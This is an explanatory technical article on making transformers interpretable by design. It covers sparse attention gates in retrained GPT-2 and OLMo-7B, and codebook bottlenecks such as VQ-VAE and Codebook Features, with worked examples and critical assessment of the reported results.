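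These results show that a penalty on edges can recover real dependencies in small simulated worlds when each object has its own token. Lei and colleagues do not prove that it always will. The 2024 abstract of *SPARTAN* described what the model learns as local causal structures, while the abstract of the 2025 conference version describes it as "context-dependent interaction structures". It is harder to tell whether the penalty recovers real dependencies in text, because nobody has a list of the correct edges between words.

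### How a gate learns to close

For each pair of positions, SPARTAN computes the dot product of the query and key and turns it into a probability with the sigmoid function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$. It then draws a gate that is 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise, and multiplies the softmax weight by the gate:

$$A_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\big), \qquad r_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k})}\, v_j$$

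A dot product of 4 opens the gate 98.2% of the time, a dot product of 0 half the time, and a dot product of −4 1.8% of the time. The gate for each position depends only on that position's dot product, so all the gates can be closed at once.

Draye and colleagues use the Gumbel-softmax trick with a straight-through gradient to train through the random draw, so a closed gate still receives a training signal, unlike a position with zero weight under sparsemax. If reading a position would have improved the prediction, the gradient can raise the probability that its gate opens next time.

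The penalty needs no random draw. The expected number of open gates is the sum of their probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}|A| = \sum_{i,j} \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$$

Three gates with query-key dot products of 4, 0 and −4 open with probabilities 0.982, 0.5 and 0.018, so the expected number of edges is 1.5. This number changes smoothly with the queries and keys, so ordinary training can reduce it.

SPARTAN and the language models count edges differently. With several layers, one token can influence another without a direct edge. If token 2 reads token 1 in the first layer and token 3 reads token 2 in the second, information can pass from token 1 to token 3. Lei and colleagues count such routes by multiplying the layers' gate matrices:

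$$\bar{A} = (A^{L} + I) \cdots (A^{2} + I)(A^{1} + I)$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the residual stream, which carries each token's own information forward. Each entry of $\bar{A}$ is the number of routes from one token to another, and SPARTAN's penalty applies to the sum of the entries. In the example, the entry from token 1 to token 3 is 1, although neither layer has that edge.

Draye and colleagues use a penalty that adds up the expected number of edges in each layer. This makes edges rare but doesn't directly discourage long chains of them, and a chain through several heads can be harder to follow than one direct edge.

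### Minimising edges under a limit on loss

The usual way to encourage sparsity is to add a fixed multiple of the penalty to the loss, but the designer has to guess the multiple. If it is too small, many edges remain, and if it is too large, the model may stop using attention altogether, as Lei and colleagues saw in SPARTAN.

They instead set a target loss $\tau$ and ask for the fewest edges that stay within it. Draye and colleagues use the same method, with cross-entropy (CE), the standard loss for predicting the next token:

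$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}|A_l| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{CE} \le \tau$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $A_l$ for the gates in layer $l$. Training can't apply a strict limit at every step, so it turns the limit into a second term with an adjustable multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\max_{\lambda > 0}\, \min_\theta\; \Big[\sum_l \mathbb{E}|A_l| + \lambda\,(\text{CE} - \tau)\Big]$$

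Training alternates between updating the model's weights to reduce the whole expression and updating the multiplier $\lambda$ according to the sign of $\text{CE} - \tau$. The multiplier grows when the loss is above its target, making accurate prediction matter more, and shrinks when the loss is below target, so the edge count matters more and gates close.

SPARTAN updates $\lambda$ by multiplying it by the exponential of the loss minus its target. With a step size of 1, a loss 0.1 above target raises $\lambda$ by about 10.5%, and a loss 0.05 below target lowers it by about 4.9%. Lei and colleagues smooth this difference with a moving average because the loss is noisy from batch to batch. They start $\lambda$ high, so the model first learns to predict and removes edges only after its loss reaches the target. They compare the procedure with GECO, which Danilo Rezende and Fabio Viola proposed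 in 2018 to balance competing terms when training another kind of neural network.

About 100,000 steps into training the 7-billion-parameter model, its loss jumped. The feedback automatically reduced the pressure to close gates until the model recovered, then increased it again.

Under this procedure, the loss settles near whatever target the researchers choose. A sparse model therefore nearly matches the original loss mostly because the researchers set the target close to it. The experiments show how few edges the model needs to reach that target.

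### What GPT-2 and OLMo kept

Draye and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, and to OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They trained the two models as follows:

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Additional training steps | 1.2 million | 400,000 |
| Loss of the original model | 3.48 | 2.25 |
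| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention edges kept | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. A rise of 0.02 in loss increases perplexity by about 2%. For OLMo-7B, the increase is about 4%. Both increases are small, but they may slightly understate the effect of sparsity itself, because further training alone might have improved the original models on the same data.

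On a 64-token text, a head has 2,080 possible edges if each token can attend to itself and every earlier token, so keeping 0.22% of them leaves an average of 4.6 per head. If the total also includes the pairs that the mask forbids, it is 4,096, and 9 edges remain. Either way, at most one query in seven has an open edge in an average head. Across GPT-2's 144 heads, the first count leaves about 660 of nearly 300,000 edges.

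OLMo-7B keeps a similar percentage of edges but many more in total. On a 512-token text, 0.44% of the permitted edges is about 578 per head, or slightly more than one per query. Across the model's 1,024 heads, that makes nearly 600,000 edges, or over 1,100 per token, compared with about 10 per token in GPT-2. A person could plausibly inspect every edge that GPT-2 uses on one short text, but not every edge that OLMo-7B uses. For the larger model, sparse attention helps only when combined with a method that selects the edges relevant to one behaviour.

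The two runs also changed the models in different ways. In GPT-2, every weight could change. For OLMo-7B, the researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $C$, whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BC$$

The rank $r$ is the narrow dimension of $B$ and $C$, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. With $r = 400$ and a square matrix of 4,096 rows, this method trains about a fifth as many parameters as full training. Draye and colleagues applied it to the query, key, value and output matrices and to both MLP matrices. Training took about two weeks, on one H100 GPU for GPT-2 and eight for OLMo-7B.

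In their first version, the researchers suggested using LoRA and distillation to reduce the data and computing power the method needs. Distillation would train the sparse model to reproduce the original's probabilities for all possible next tokens. This would be stricter than a limit on loss, because two models can have the same average loss but make different mistakes.

The authors conclude from their evaluations that the sparse models retain the originals' capabilities. They add that a fuller study should examine larger models and tasks that need dense or long-range attention. Most next-token predictions don't need such attention, so a small average loss of accuracy could still be concentrated in the tasks that do.

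### Smaller circuits, with one exception

Having few edges in total doesn't guarantee that a model will use a smaller circuit for a particular task, because it could use the same heads with fewer edges in each, or build longer chains. Draye and colleagues therefore looked for the smallest number of top-ranked heads, and separately of top-ranked edges, that preserved 90% of a model's preference for the correct answer.

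On a copying task that relies on induction heads, sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads where the original needed 61. The other tasks were these:

- In greater-than, the model completes "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13" with a number above 63.
- In indirect object identification, it reads "Then, Mary and John went to the park. Mary gave a ball to" and should answer "John".
- In the docstring task, which the researchers gave only to OLMo-7B, it has to pick out a particular argument of a function to complete the function's documentation.

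Across these tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. At the low end of the range for heads, a researcher would still have to explain most of the original heads.

The edge circuits also shrank by a smaller factor than the models' total edge counts, which fell by a factor of about 227 in OLMo-7B and 455 in GPT-2. So a larger share of the remaining edges takes part in a given task, as would be expected if training closed mostly unneeded edges. The comparison is rough because the task prompts differ in length from the training texts.

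In their main analysis, Draye and colleagues ranked heads separately for each sentence. They also tried pooling the scores across sentences to produce a single ranking for the whole task. The exception occurred with this pooled ranking, where sparse GPT-2 needed more heads than the original for the greater-than task. They suggest that the sparse model may use different circuits for different examples of the task.

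If that is correct, small circuits for single sentences don't combine into a simple explanation of the task. For example, a model might use five heads for years in the 1300s and another five for years in the 1700s. Each explanation is short, but a researcher who studied only the first would be wrong about how the model compares years in general. A penalty on the number of edges used per text does not reward reusing the same edges across texts. In the other comparisons, the pooled ranking did give smaller circuits for the sparse models.

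### Digits that attend to the right digits

The clearest attention patterns come from a toy experiment on two-digit addition. Draye and colleagues trained a small transformer with ordinary attention and another with gates. Each had four layers and one head per layer. The vocabulary's 13 tokens were the ten digits and the symbols "+", "=" and "?". Both models learned to add correctly.

To add 58 and 67 by hand, one first adds 8 and 7, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 5, 6 and the carried 1. The sparse model's attention follows a similar order. In the first layer, each digit of the answer attends to the two input digits in the matching column. In the second, it attends to the position with the carry information only if there is something to carry. The ordinary model spreads its attention over many positions, and no such procedure is visible in it.

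The toy addition model is a good demonstration that sparse attention can expose an algorithm. It is weaker evidence about post-training, because the researchers applied the sparsity penalty from the start and with a fixed strength, so the model never had a dense mechanism to convert. Addition also has a known procedure with a few discrete steps, so the right pattern is unusually easy to recognise. Draye and colleagues leave open whether training a language model with the penalty from the beginning would produce different or simpler circuits.

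### Explaining why an edge exists

For language, the researchers combined sparse attention with cross-layer transcoders. An attribution graph built from transcoder features can show, for example, that a feature for "large" at one position raises the probability of "small" at a later one. The usual graph holds attention fixed, so it doesn't show which heads carried that influence or why they attended to those positions.

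Draye and colleagues call the missing step attention attribution. The query and the key behind an edge are each approximately a sum of contributions from active features. If the query's contributions are $f_a$ and the key's are $g_b$, the score before scaling is

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_a \sum_b (W_Q f_a) \cdot (W_K g_b)$$

With 40 active features on each side, the attention score for one edge is a sum of 1,600 terms. In the original GPT-2, any of the 144 heads could connect the two positions directly, and others could connect them through intermediate positions. Analysing all of them is possible, but it takes a lot of work and the results are hard to summarise. Gates reduce this work by eliminating most candidate heads and edges before a researcher starts to decompose scores.

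Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with 24,576 features per layer on both the original and the sparse GPT-2. Accounting for the same share of the influence between features took 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model. But each remaining pair still has to be broken down into features.

The researchers' worked example is the prompt *The opposite of "large" is "*, which the model should continue with "small". The graph began with 459 active features, and 82 remained after the researchers removed the less influential ones. Most of the 82 belonged to four groups, related to opposition and comparison, size, text in quotation marks (which the researchers call brackets), and the final answer.

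A few heads attended from the last position to the word "large" and almost nowhere else. In head 6 of layer 8, features for size and opposition made the key at "large" match strongly with the query at the end of the prompt. The researchers propose that the model detects the relation of opposites at "large", the heads copy information from there to the last position, and their value and output matrices convert the representation of largeness into one of smallness.

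The explanation is plausible, and more complete than a graph with unexplained attention, but it depends on feature labels, some of which are imprecise. One feature in the opposition group responds to "opposite" and "opposing", but another responds to "wider" in phrases such as "the wider region" and could equally belong with the features for size. The graph's replacement score is 0.82, which means that roughly a fifth of the influence passes through the transcoder's errors rather than through labelled features. One way to test whether the account generalises would be to change "large" to "hot" and check whether the same heads help the model produce "cold".

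### A closed gate can still affect the output

A position can still affect a head's output when its gate is zero. The gate multiplies the softmax weight, but the softmax denominator still includes every visible position. A closed gate therefore keeps the position's value vector out of the head's output, but the position's key still makes the other weights smaller.

Suppose each query and key in a head has 64 numbers, as in GPT-2. The query's dot product is 4 with the key at one position, whose gate is open, and −4 with the keys at all other positions, whose gates are closed. Dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ gives scores of 0.5 and −0.5.

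| Visible positions | Weight of the open edge | Weight if closed positions left the denominator |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 1 |
| 64 | 0.04 | 1 |

The head has the same single open edge in every row, but it passes on much less information when there are more closed positions. The tokens in the closed positions also matter. With two visible positions, changing the closed token to lower its dot product from −4 to −40 raises the open edge's weight from 0.73 to nearly 1. This changes the output by over a third, although the graph shows no connection to that token.

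A model can avoid most of this effect by making its dot products more extreme. With values of 40 and −40 instead of 4 and −4, the open edge has a weight of 0.997 even among 64 positions. Only an experiment can show whether a trained model does this, but the gate penalty only weakly favors it, because lowering a dot product from −4 to −40 reduces the expected edge count by just 0.018.

As far as the published details show, the equation is written as intended. Lei and colleagues call the gates a mask, and masks normally remove positions before softmax, but their equation leaves the gate out of the denominator. In their appendix, Draye and colleagues describe their own attention as standard attention with one extra pointwise multiplication by the gates, which agrees with the equation.

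Closed edges can still affect the output through the attention denominator, so ignoring them when analysing these models is not entirely safe. A researcher should also remove the closed positions from the denominator and measure how much the output changes. Building this removal into the model would ensure that closed edges have no influence, but the open weights would then sum to one, so a head with a single open edge would always give it a weight of one.

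### Does the sparse model explain the original?

Draye and colleagues suggest that their method could help clean up trained models and that much of the computation in ordinary attention is redundant. Their experiments support the claim that, after substantial retraining, a model can reach similar loss with far fewer edges. This is weaker than the claim that the sparse model preserves the original mechanism and removes redundant computation around it, which is how both suggestions could be read.

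To preserve the same share of their copying behaviour, the sparse model needed 9 heads and the original needed 61, so those 9 heads are unlikely to be the whole mechanism in the original. The original may contain the same 9 heads and 52 others that each make a small contribution, or retraining may have moved the work of many heads into a few. In the first case, the 9 heads should also rank near the top in the original, and keeping only them should preserve much of its copying ability. In the second, they might do very little in the original model.

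The researchers write that training lets the model reorganise its connections, which fits the second possibility at least as well. GPT-2's sparsity training ran for 1.2 million steps and could change all of its weights. So a circuit found in sparse GPT-2 is a hypothesis about the original model, and needs testing there before anyone relies on it.

The question matters less if developers use the sparse model instead of the original, because they would then be studying the model they run. They would only have to accept its slightly higher loss and any hidden weaknesses. Post-training is attractive for this purpose because developers don't need to train a new model from scratch.

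Even then, some of the computation may have moved into the MLPs, which stay dense and had trainable weights in both training runs. For example, a head in the original model might read two nouns separately. In the sparse model, an earlier MLP could combine information about both nouns at one position, and a later head could read the result through a single edge. The attention graph would be simpler, but the vector that the later head reads would be harder to interpret.

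Draye and colleagues find that circuits in the sparse models contain fewer MLPs as well as fewer heads. This is evidence against a simple shift of computation from attention to the MLPs, but counting MLPs doesn't measure how much each one computes, and GPT-2 has only 12, each with 3,072 neurons. A better test would compare how many transcoder features the original and sparse models need to reconstruct their MLPs equally accurately. If the sparse model needed more, training would have simplified its attention partly by making its MLPs more complex.

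The researchers recommend combining sparse attention with methods that constrain weights, activate only parts of the MLPs, or limit superposition. A survey by Barez and colleagues lists attention-sparse training as one of five kinds of interpretability by design, alongside feature-sparse and weight-sparse training. Draye co-wrote the survey, so this listing isn't independent confirmation of the results.

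### Texts longer than the training examples

GPT-2 can process 1,024 tokens and OLMo-7B 2,048, but the researchers trained the sparse versions on texts of only 64 and 512 tokens. Texts this short leave out many of the situations in which attention is most useful, such as finding a name from several pages earlier. A gate needed for those situations might rarely help within 64 tokens, so the penalty would train the model to keep it closed, and the loss on short texts would not show the damage.

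Long texts are a particular problem for heads that average over every token they can see, like the bracket-counting head that Gao and colleagues traced. On a 64-token text, such a head needs 2,080 edges, over three times as many as all of sparse GPT-2 keeps on average, if the percentage refers to permitted edges. On 1,024 tokens it needs 524,800. By the penalty's measure, the head is extremely complex, though a person can describe it in one sentence. Training will tend to replace it with something that uses fewer edges, even if the replacement is harder to understand.

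The longer prompts for OLMo-7B are a first step beyond very short texts. In one version of the indirect-object task, several clauses about two friends' meeting come before the model has to predict who received the ball, and the sparse model still had smaller circuits. A stronger test would hold the loss target fixed, train on progressively longer texts, and report the number of edges per query as well as the percentage. If a head still uses about one edge per query as texts get longer, its percentage will fall while the total number of edges a person has to read rises.

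## Codebooks: replacing activations with a few learned vectors

A codebook limits a layer's output to vectors from a learned list, or sums of a few of them, whereas sparse attention puts no limit on the vectors that pass along the open edges. Engineers used codebooks for data compression decades before anyone tried using them to interpret language models.

### Vector quantization

Vector quantization replaces a vector $x$ with the closest entry in a finite list. The list is the codebook, and each entry $e_k$ is a code:

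$$k^* = \arg\min_k \lVert x - e_k \rVert^2, \qquad \hat{x} = e_{k^*}$$

Robert Gray described the technique in a signal-processing magazine in 1984. If the sender and receiver both have the codebook, the sender only needs to transmit the index of the chosen code. A vector of 64 numbers takes 1,024 bits at 16 bits per number, while the index of one of 512 codes takes 9 bits. With $K$ codes, the message carries at most $\log_2 K$ bits, however long the vectors are.

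The usual way to fit a codebook to data is k-means clustering. It assigns each data vector to its nearest code, moves each code to the average of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the codes stop moving. K-means is harder to use inside a neural network because the vectors change as the network trains.

Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, trained a codebook and a network together. Their network, the VQ-VAE, is an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an input $x$ into a vector $z$, the network replaces $z$ with the nearest code $e_k$, and its decoder reconstructs the input from that code. Because the choice of code is discrete, training uses the straight-through estimator, which copies the gradient from the decoder's input to the encoder's output. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes these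 gradients as biased but effective.

The copied gradient bypasses the codes, so they need a loss of their own. Training minimises a sum of three terms:

$$L = -\log p(x \mid e_k) + \lVert \text{sg}[z] - e_k \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert z - \text{sg}[e_k] \rVert^2$$

The first term measures how badly the decoder reconstructs the input. In the other two, sg (stop-gradient) means training treats the bracketed quantity as a constant. The second term, which *Generative Models* (2026) calls the codebook loss, therefore moves only the code. The third, the commitment loss, moves only the encoder's output. In one dimension, if the encoder outputs 0.8 and the nearest code is 0.5, the codebook loss pulls the code up towards 0.8. The commitment loss pulls the output down towards 0.5, with a quarter of the force at the researchers' setting of $\beta = 0.25$. Without the commitment loss, the encoder's outputs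 could keep growing faster than the codes could follow.

VQ-VAE showed that a network can reconstruct images and speech from a compact discrete code. Van den Oord and colleagues compressed images of 128 × 128 pixels into a grid of 32 × 32 codes from a codebook of 512, which took about 43 times fewer bits. The reconstructions looked only slightly blurrier than the originals. On a standard set of small images, VQ-VAE needed 4.67 bits per dimension, compared with 4.51 for a similar autoencoder with continuous vectors. On recorded speech, the reconstructions kept the words but changed the intonation. Since the network was trained without word labels, this was an early sign that codes can capture content that people recognise without being taught it.

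The researchers also tried a softer method, which starts with blends of codes and gradually hardens them into single choices. When they trained with it from scratch, the decoder always learned to undo the blending, and no real quantization occurred. A blend of codes can carry as much information as the original vector, so a model that is only approximately discrete may not be discrete at all.

### Dead codes

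During VQ-VAE training, each input updates only the code it selects. A code that starts far from all the encoder's outputs is therefore never selected and never moves. Researchers call this a dead code, and when a large share of the codebook is dead, they call it codebook collapse. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026) notes that collapse can be especially severe in large codebooks.

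Łańcucki, Marxer and colleagues (2020) found in *Robust Training of Vector Quantized Bottleneck Models* that the relative length of codes and encoder outputs affects which codes get trained. Suppose the encoder outputs (0.1, 0) and the codebook contains (−1, 0) and (2, 0). The distances are 1.1 and 1.9, so the nearest code is (−1, 0), which points in the opposite direction. If all the outputs are this short, nearly all of them go to the shortest code and the other codes get no training.

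In a speech-recognition network, they measured codebook use by perplexity, which here means the effective number of codes in use:

| Network | Effective number of codes | Phoneme error rate |
|---|---|---|
| No codebook | – | 11.6% |
| Plain vector quantization | 16 | 16.9% |
| With all three remedies | 574 | 9.8% |

The remedies were to rescale the encoder's outputs, train the codes ten times faster than the rest of the network, and periodically rebuild the codebook by clustering recent outputs. The network did much worse than one without a codebook when most of its codes were dead, but better when hundreds were in use, perhaps because the bottleneck prevented overfitting.

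Some codes still fall out of use during training. In *Beyond Stationarity*, Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the encoder's drift, since only the selected codes follow it. They propose moving the unselected codes as well. *NSVQ* (2026) reviews other methods, which let several codes share each update or replace inactive codes with recent activations. *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) reports better reconstructions after resetting inactive codes to averages of recent encoder outputs.

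Dead codes leave fewer live codes to cover everything the layer represents, so some live codes will stand for several things, which makes the model harder to interpret. A dead code is not itself a problem for interpretation, because it has no meaning to find.

### Splitting a vector into chunks

Product quantization allows more distinct outputs without a huge codebook by cutting a vector into equal chunks and giving each chunk its own codebook. Two codebooks of 100 codes each allow 10,000 combinations, but the network stores only 200 short codes.

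Splitting a vector into chunks makes the codes harder to interpret, because each code describes only part of the vector. Each chunk is a group of coordinates, and in a space like the residual stream, individual coordinates needn't mean anything. A feature that spreads over the whole vector then has no single code, unless training rearranges the vector to fit the chunks.

### Quantized keys for faster attention

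A transformer can contain codebooks without being any easier to read. Lingle (2023), in *Transformer-VQ*, quantizes only the keys in attention, and does so for speed. When many earlier tokens share the same key code, a query gives them all the same score, so the model can add up their values in advance. Leaving aside the most recent tokens, which the model handles separately, the output of a head at position $i$ becomes

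$$r_i = \frac{\sum_s \exp(q_i \cdot c_s)\, U_s}{\sum_s \exp(q_i \cdot c_s)\, N_s}$$

where $c_s$ is a key code, $N_s$ is the number of earlier tokens with that code, and $U_s$ is the sum of their value vectors. With 512 codes, each new token requires about the same work however long the text is. Lingle's model trained over 3 times faster than an ordinary transformer of the same design on texts of 8,192 tokens, and over 12 times faster on texts of 32,768. A version with 1.3 billion parameters came close to the best published result on a collection of old books, with a perplexity of 26.6 compared with 26.5.

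The key codes sort earlier tokens into at most 512 groups, which a person could in principle list. But every group still receives some attention weight, and the values remain continuous, so the codes do not limit how many positions a head reads from or what it reads there. Lingle tested prediction and speed but did not examine what the codes meant.

### How codebook features work

*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) adds codebooks to language models to make the models interpretable. The method starts with a trained transformer and inserts a codebook after each attention head, after each MLP, or both. A head's codebook acts on the weighted sum of values, before the output matrix. An MLP's codebook acts on the MLP's output, before the model adds it to the residual stream. The residual stream has no codebook because interrupting it makes deep networks hard to train.

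A codebook contains $C$ codes, usually 10,000, each as long as the activation it replaces. At every token position, the model does the following with an activation $a$:

1. It computes the cosine similarity between $a$ and each code $c_i$, which is $a \cdot c_i / (\lVert a \rVert \lVert c_i \rVert)$. This measures how closely their directions agree.
2. It selects the $k$ codes with the highest similarity.
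3. It replaces $a$ with the plain sum of those codes.

Suppose a codebook contains the codes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). The activation (0.9, 0.5) has cosine similarities of 0.87, 0.49 and 0.96 with them. With $k = 1$, the model selects the third code and outputs (0.7, 0.7). Tripling the activation to (2.7, 1.5) doesn't change its direction, so the output stays the same. With $k = 2$, the output is the sum of the first and third codes, (1.7, 0.7), regardless of the activation's length.

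The codebook therefore discards magnitude. A code is only on or off, whereas an SAE keeps a strength for each active entry. This makes a code easier to interpret, because nobody has to decide whether a value of 0.52 means a feature is present. It also prevents the model from passing information through many weak activations, since an unselected code contributes nothing. But many properties come in degrees, so to distinguish mild from strong annoyance, a model needs separate codes or different combinations of codes, and a reader then has to recognise that they belong together.

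Training combines two losses with equal weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \text{MSE}\big(\mathcal{C}(a),\, \text{sg}[a]\big)$$

Training uses two losses. The first is the usual loss for predicting the next token. The second is the mean squared difference between the codebook's output $\mathcal{C}(a)$ and its input, which stops the codes from growing without limit, as cosine similarity would otherwise allow. This second loss corresponds to VQ-VAE's codebook loss. There is no commitment loss, because Tamkin and colleagues found that letting the second loss's gradient reach the input damaged the model's abilities. Unlike in VQ-VAE, the selected codes also learn from the next-token loss, so they can become useful for prediction as well as close to the activations they replace.

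If both the heads and the MLPs have codebooks, everything the layers write to the residual stream is discrete. A model with four layers, four heads per layer and $k = 1$ selects 16 head codes and 4 MLP codes at each position. Those 20 codes and the token's identity fully determine the residual stream there, whereas an ordinary transformer's state has no comparably short description.

### How much a codebook can transmit

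The order of the selected codes doesn't matter, so the number of possible outputs is the number of ways to choose $k$ codes from $C$. The capacity in bits is the logarithm of that number, rounded up:

$$\left\lceil \log_2 \binom{C}{k} \right\rceil$$

One code chosen from 10,000 carries at most 14 bits, 8 codes carry 91, and 100 codes carry 804. A vector of 1,024 numbers takes 16,384 bits at 16 bits per number, or 4,096 at 4 bits. In a summary for FAR.AI, a research organisation, Tamkin and colleagues write that next-token accuracy usually falls by less than 5% even when a codebook cuts the information in an activation more than 100-fold.

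That factor overstates the compression in their main language model, which has 410 million parameters and codebooks on its attention heads. Each layer divides its 1,024 dimensions among 16 heads, and each head has its own codebook. A head's vector has 64 numbers and takes 1,024 bits, so replacing it with 8 codes, which take about 91 bits, cuts the capacity by a factor of about 11. The MLPs have no codebooks, so their outputs keep their full capacity. The bottleneck is still narrow, but the 91-bit limit applies to each head rather than to the whole layer.

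### A test with known states

To check whether codes correspond to real features, Tamkin and colleagues generated data with known features using a finite-state machine, a system that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them by set rules. Theirs had 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, and each could lead to 10 others with equal probability. The model received a sequence such as 18, 00, 39 as the digits 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9, so to predict well it had to combine pairs of digits into states and learn which states could follow. The transformer had four layers, four heads per layer and vectors of 128 numbers.

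They concentrated on a model with $k = 1$ and codebooks on both heads and MLPs. In its last three MLP layers they found state codes, each of which responds to the second digit of one particular state. One code responded to the 0 in 40. They also found codes for a particular state followed by a particular first digit of the next state. The data allowed 686 such combinations.

They then treated each state code as a detector for its state and measured its precision, the share of its activations that were correct. They compared it with the best single neuron for that state, setting the neuron's threshold so that it detected the same share of the state's occurrences as the code did. The codes averaged 97.1% precision and the best neurons 70.5%. This is good evidence that codes are easier to interpret than single neurons, but single neurons are a weak baseline. If the model spreads a feature over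 several neurons, a combination of them would detect it better than any one alone.

Tamkin and colleagues conclude that the codebooks overcome superposition in this setting. The 100 states alone don't establish that, since 128 dimensions are enough for each state to have its own. The 686 combinations exceed the number of dimensions and provide most of the evidence on superposition. In the first layer, nearly all the codes the researchers checked were pure, meaning each responded to a single state or combination. Purity declined in later layers. States that shared a code tended to have similar continuations, and the researchers suggest that later layers represent the coming prediction more than the current state.

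The counts of live codes fit this account. Each codebook had 10,000 codes, but the four MLP codebooks used only 11, 1,027, 943 and 247 of them. The last codebook's 247 codes are too few for each of the 686 combinations to have its own. Dead codes still seem to help during training, because models that started with smaller codebooks were less accurate.

### Swapping one state for another

A code can match a state perfectly without affecting what the model does, so Tamkin and colleagues tested for an effect by swapping codes. For instance, when the model had just read state 40, they could replace the code for 40 with the code for 59 and let the model continue. If the model relies on the code to track the state, it should predict the successors of 59.

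On average over 500 random pairs, swapping the state codes in the MLP layers moved the predictions most of the way to those of the new state. Swapping the codes for a state plus a digit made the predictions almost identical to the target. Swapping the code in only one MLP layer, or the codes in all the attention heads, had a much smaller effect. The model stores the state in several MLP layers, so someone who changed a state's code in just one of them would wrongly conclude that the code hardly mattered.

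### The readable model makes many mistakes

The codebook model in these experiments does not model the state machine well. Tamkin and colleagues had each model generate sequences and measured the percentage of transitions that the machine allows. The codebook model they analysed reached 63.65%, compared with 96.77% for the model without codebooks. Picking states at random would reach 10%.

| Codebooks | Codes active in each | Capacity of each, in bits | Next-token accuracy | Valid transitions |
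|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 46.36% | 96.77% |
| Heads only | 1 of 2,000 | 11 | 46.33% | 96.39% |
| Heads and MLPs (the model analysed) | 1 of 10,000 | 14 | 45.27% | 63.65% |
| Heads and MLPs | 4 of 2,000 | 40 | 46.04% | 76.32% |
| Heads and MLPs | 16 of 20,000 | 185 | 46.32% | 91.53% |
| Heads and MLPs | 128 of 20,000 | about 1,110 | 46.38% | 95.82% |

With codebooks only on the heads, the model was 96.39% accurate, nearly the same as without codebooks. But the researchers studied state codes in the MLP codebooks, which this model lacks. With codebooks on both the heads and the MLPs, accuracy recovered only as the number of active codes rose. The last model in the table uses 128 codes to describe a vector of 128 numbers, and each of its MLP codebooks can transmit more than half as many bits as the vector would take at 16 bits per number. This model is accurate, but nobody has shown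 that its codes are as clear as those of the $k = 1$ model.

The codes may be easy to read partly because the model has lost distinctions between states. If two states with slightly different successors share a code, the model will sometimes produce a transition from one that only the other allows. This would explain some of the errors, but testing it would require checking whether they occur in states that share codes.

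In the analysed model, next-token accuracy fell by about one percentage point, while the share of valid transitions fell by 33 points. Because the next state is random, even a perfect model predicts fewer than half of the digits correctly, and a serious failure to track the state barely changes average accuracy.

### Codebooks in language models

Tamkin and colleagues trained codebook versions of two language models. One was a one-layer model with 21 million parameters, trained on children's stories. The other was a 24-layer model with 410 million parameters from the Pythia series, which they trained further on Wikipedia articles. On the children's stories, codebooks on the MLP with $k = 100$ cost nothing, and codebooks on the heads with $k = 8$ raised the loss from 1.57 to 1.66. The larger model lost more:

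| Model | Loss | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 410M, no codebooks | 2.41 | 50.52% |
| 410M, heads, k = 64 | 2.55 | 48.44% |
| 410M, MLPs in 16 chunks, k = 64 | 2.57 | 48.46% |
| 160M, no codebooks | 2.72 | 46.75% |
| 410M, heads, k = 8 | 2.74 | 46.68% |
| 410M, MLPs, k = 100 | 3.03 | 42.47% |

The researchers chose to analyze the version with $k = 8$ on the heads. Its loss of 2.74 is about that of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters, so the constraint raised the loss about as much as removing over 60% of the parameters would. This increase of 0.33 raises perplexity by about 39%, whereas Draye and colleagues allowed increases of about 2% and 4% when they made attention sparse, though in different models and on different data. The codebook model is also slower because it must search its codebooks.

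A larger $k$ recovers much of the loss but weakens the case that the codes are readable. With $k = 64$, each head sums as many codes as its vector has dimensions. Even with $k = 8$, the model's 384 heads select 3,072 codes for every token, far more than a person could read. None of the 410M versions in the comparison has codebooks on both heads and MLPs, so a list of codes could not fully describe the residual stream in any of them.

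The grouped MLP model uses product quantization and is 6 points more accurate than the ungrouped one. However, the researchers also trained its codes ten times faster, and they report that this alone raised accuracy by 4% to 5%. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from splitting the vectors. Łańcucki and colleagues also found that training the codes faster helped in speech recognition.

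### Why the model itself has to change

A codebook that fitted a finished model without changing it would explain that model directly. Tamkin and colleagues tested this by freezing the model and training only the codes. In other versions they trained only the codes and only for reconstruction, or started from random weights instead of a trained model. These results are for codebooks on the heads:

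| Data | Full method | Random start | Only codes trained | Only codes trained, for reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's stories | 57.91% | 55.67% | 47.08% | 51.73% |
| State machine (valid transitions) | 96.39% | 52.35% | 58.48% | 43.44% |
| Wikipedia | 46.16% | 38.53% | 31.22% | 28.35% |

Codes can't replace the activations of a frozen model without a large loss of accuracy. The rest of the network has to adapt to them, so the codes describe the adapted network. As with sparse attention after post-training, a mechanism found in the codebook model is only a hypothesis about the original. The results for models trained from random weights are harder to interpret, because the researchers didn't tune each version thoroughly and these models may need more training.

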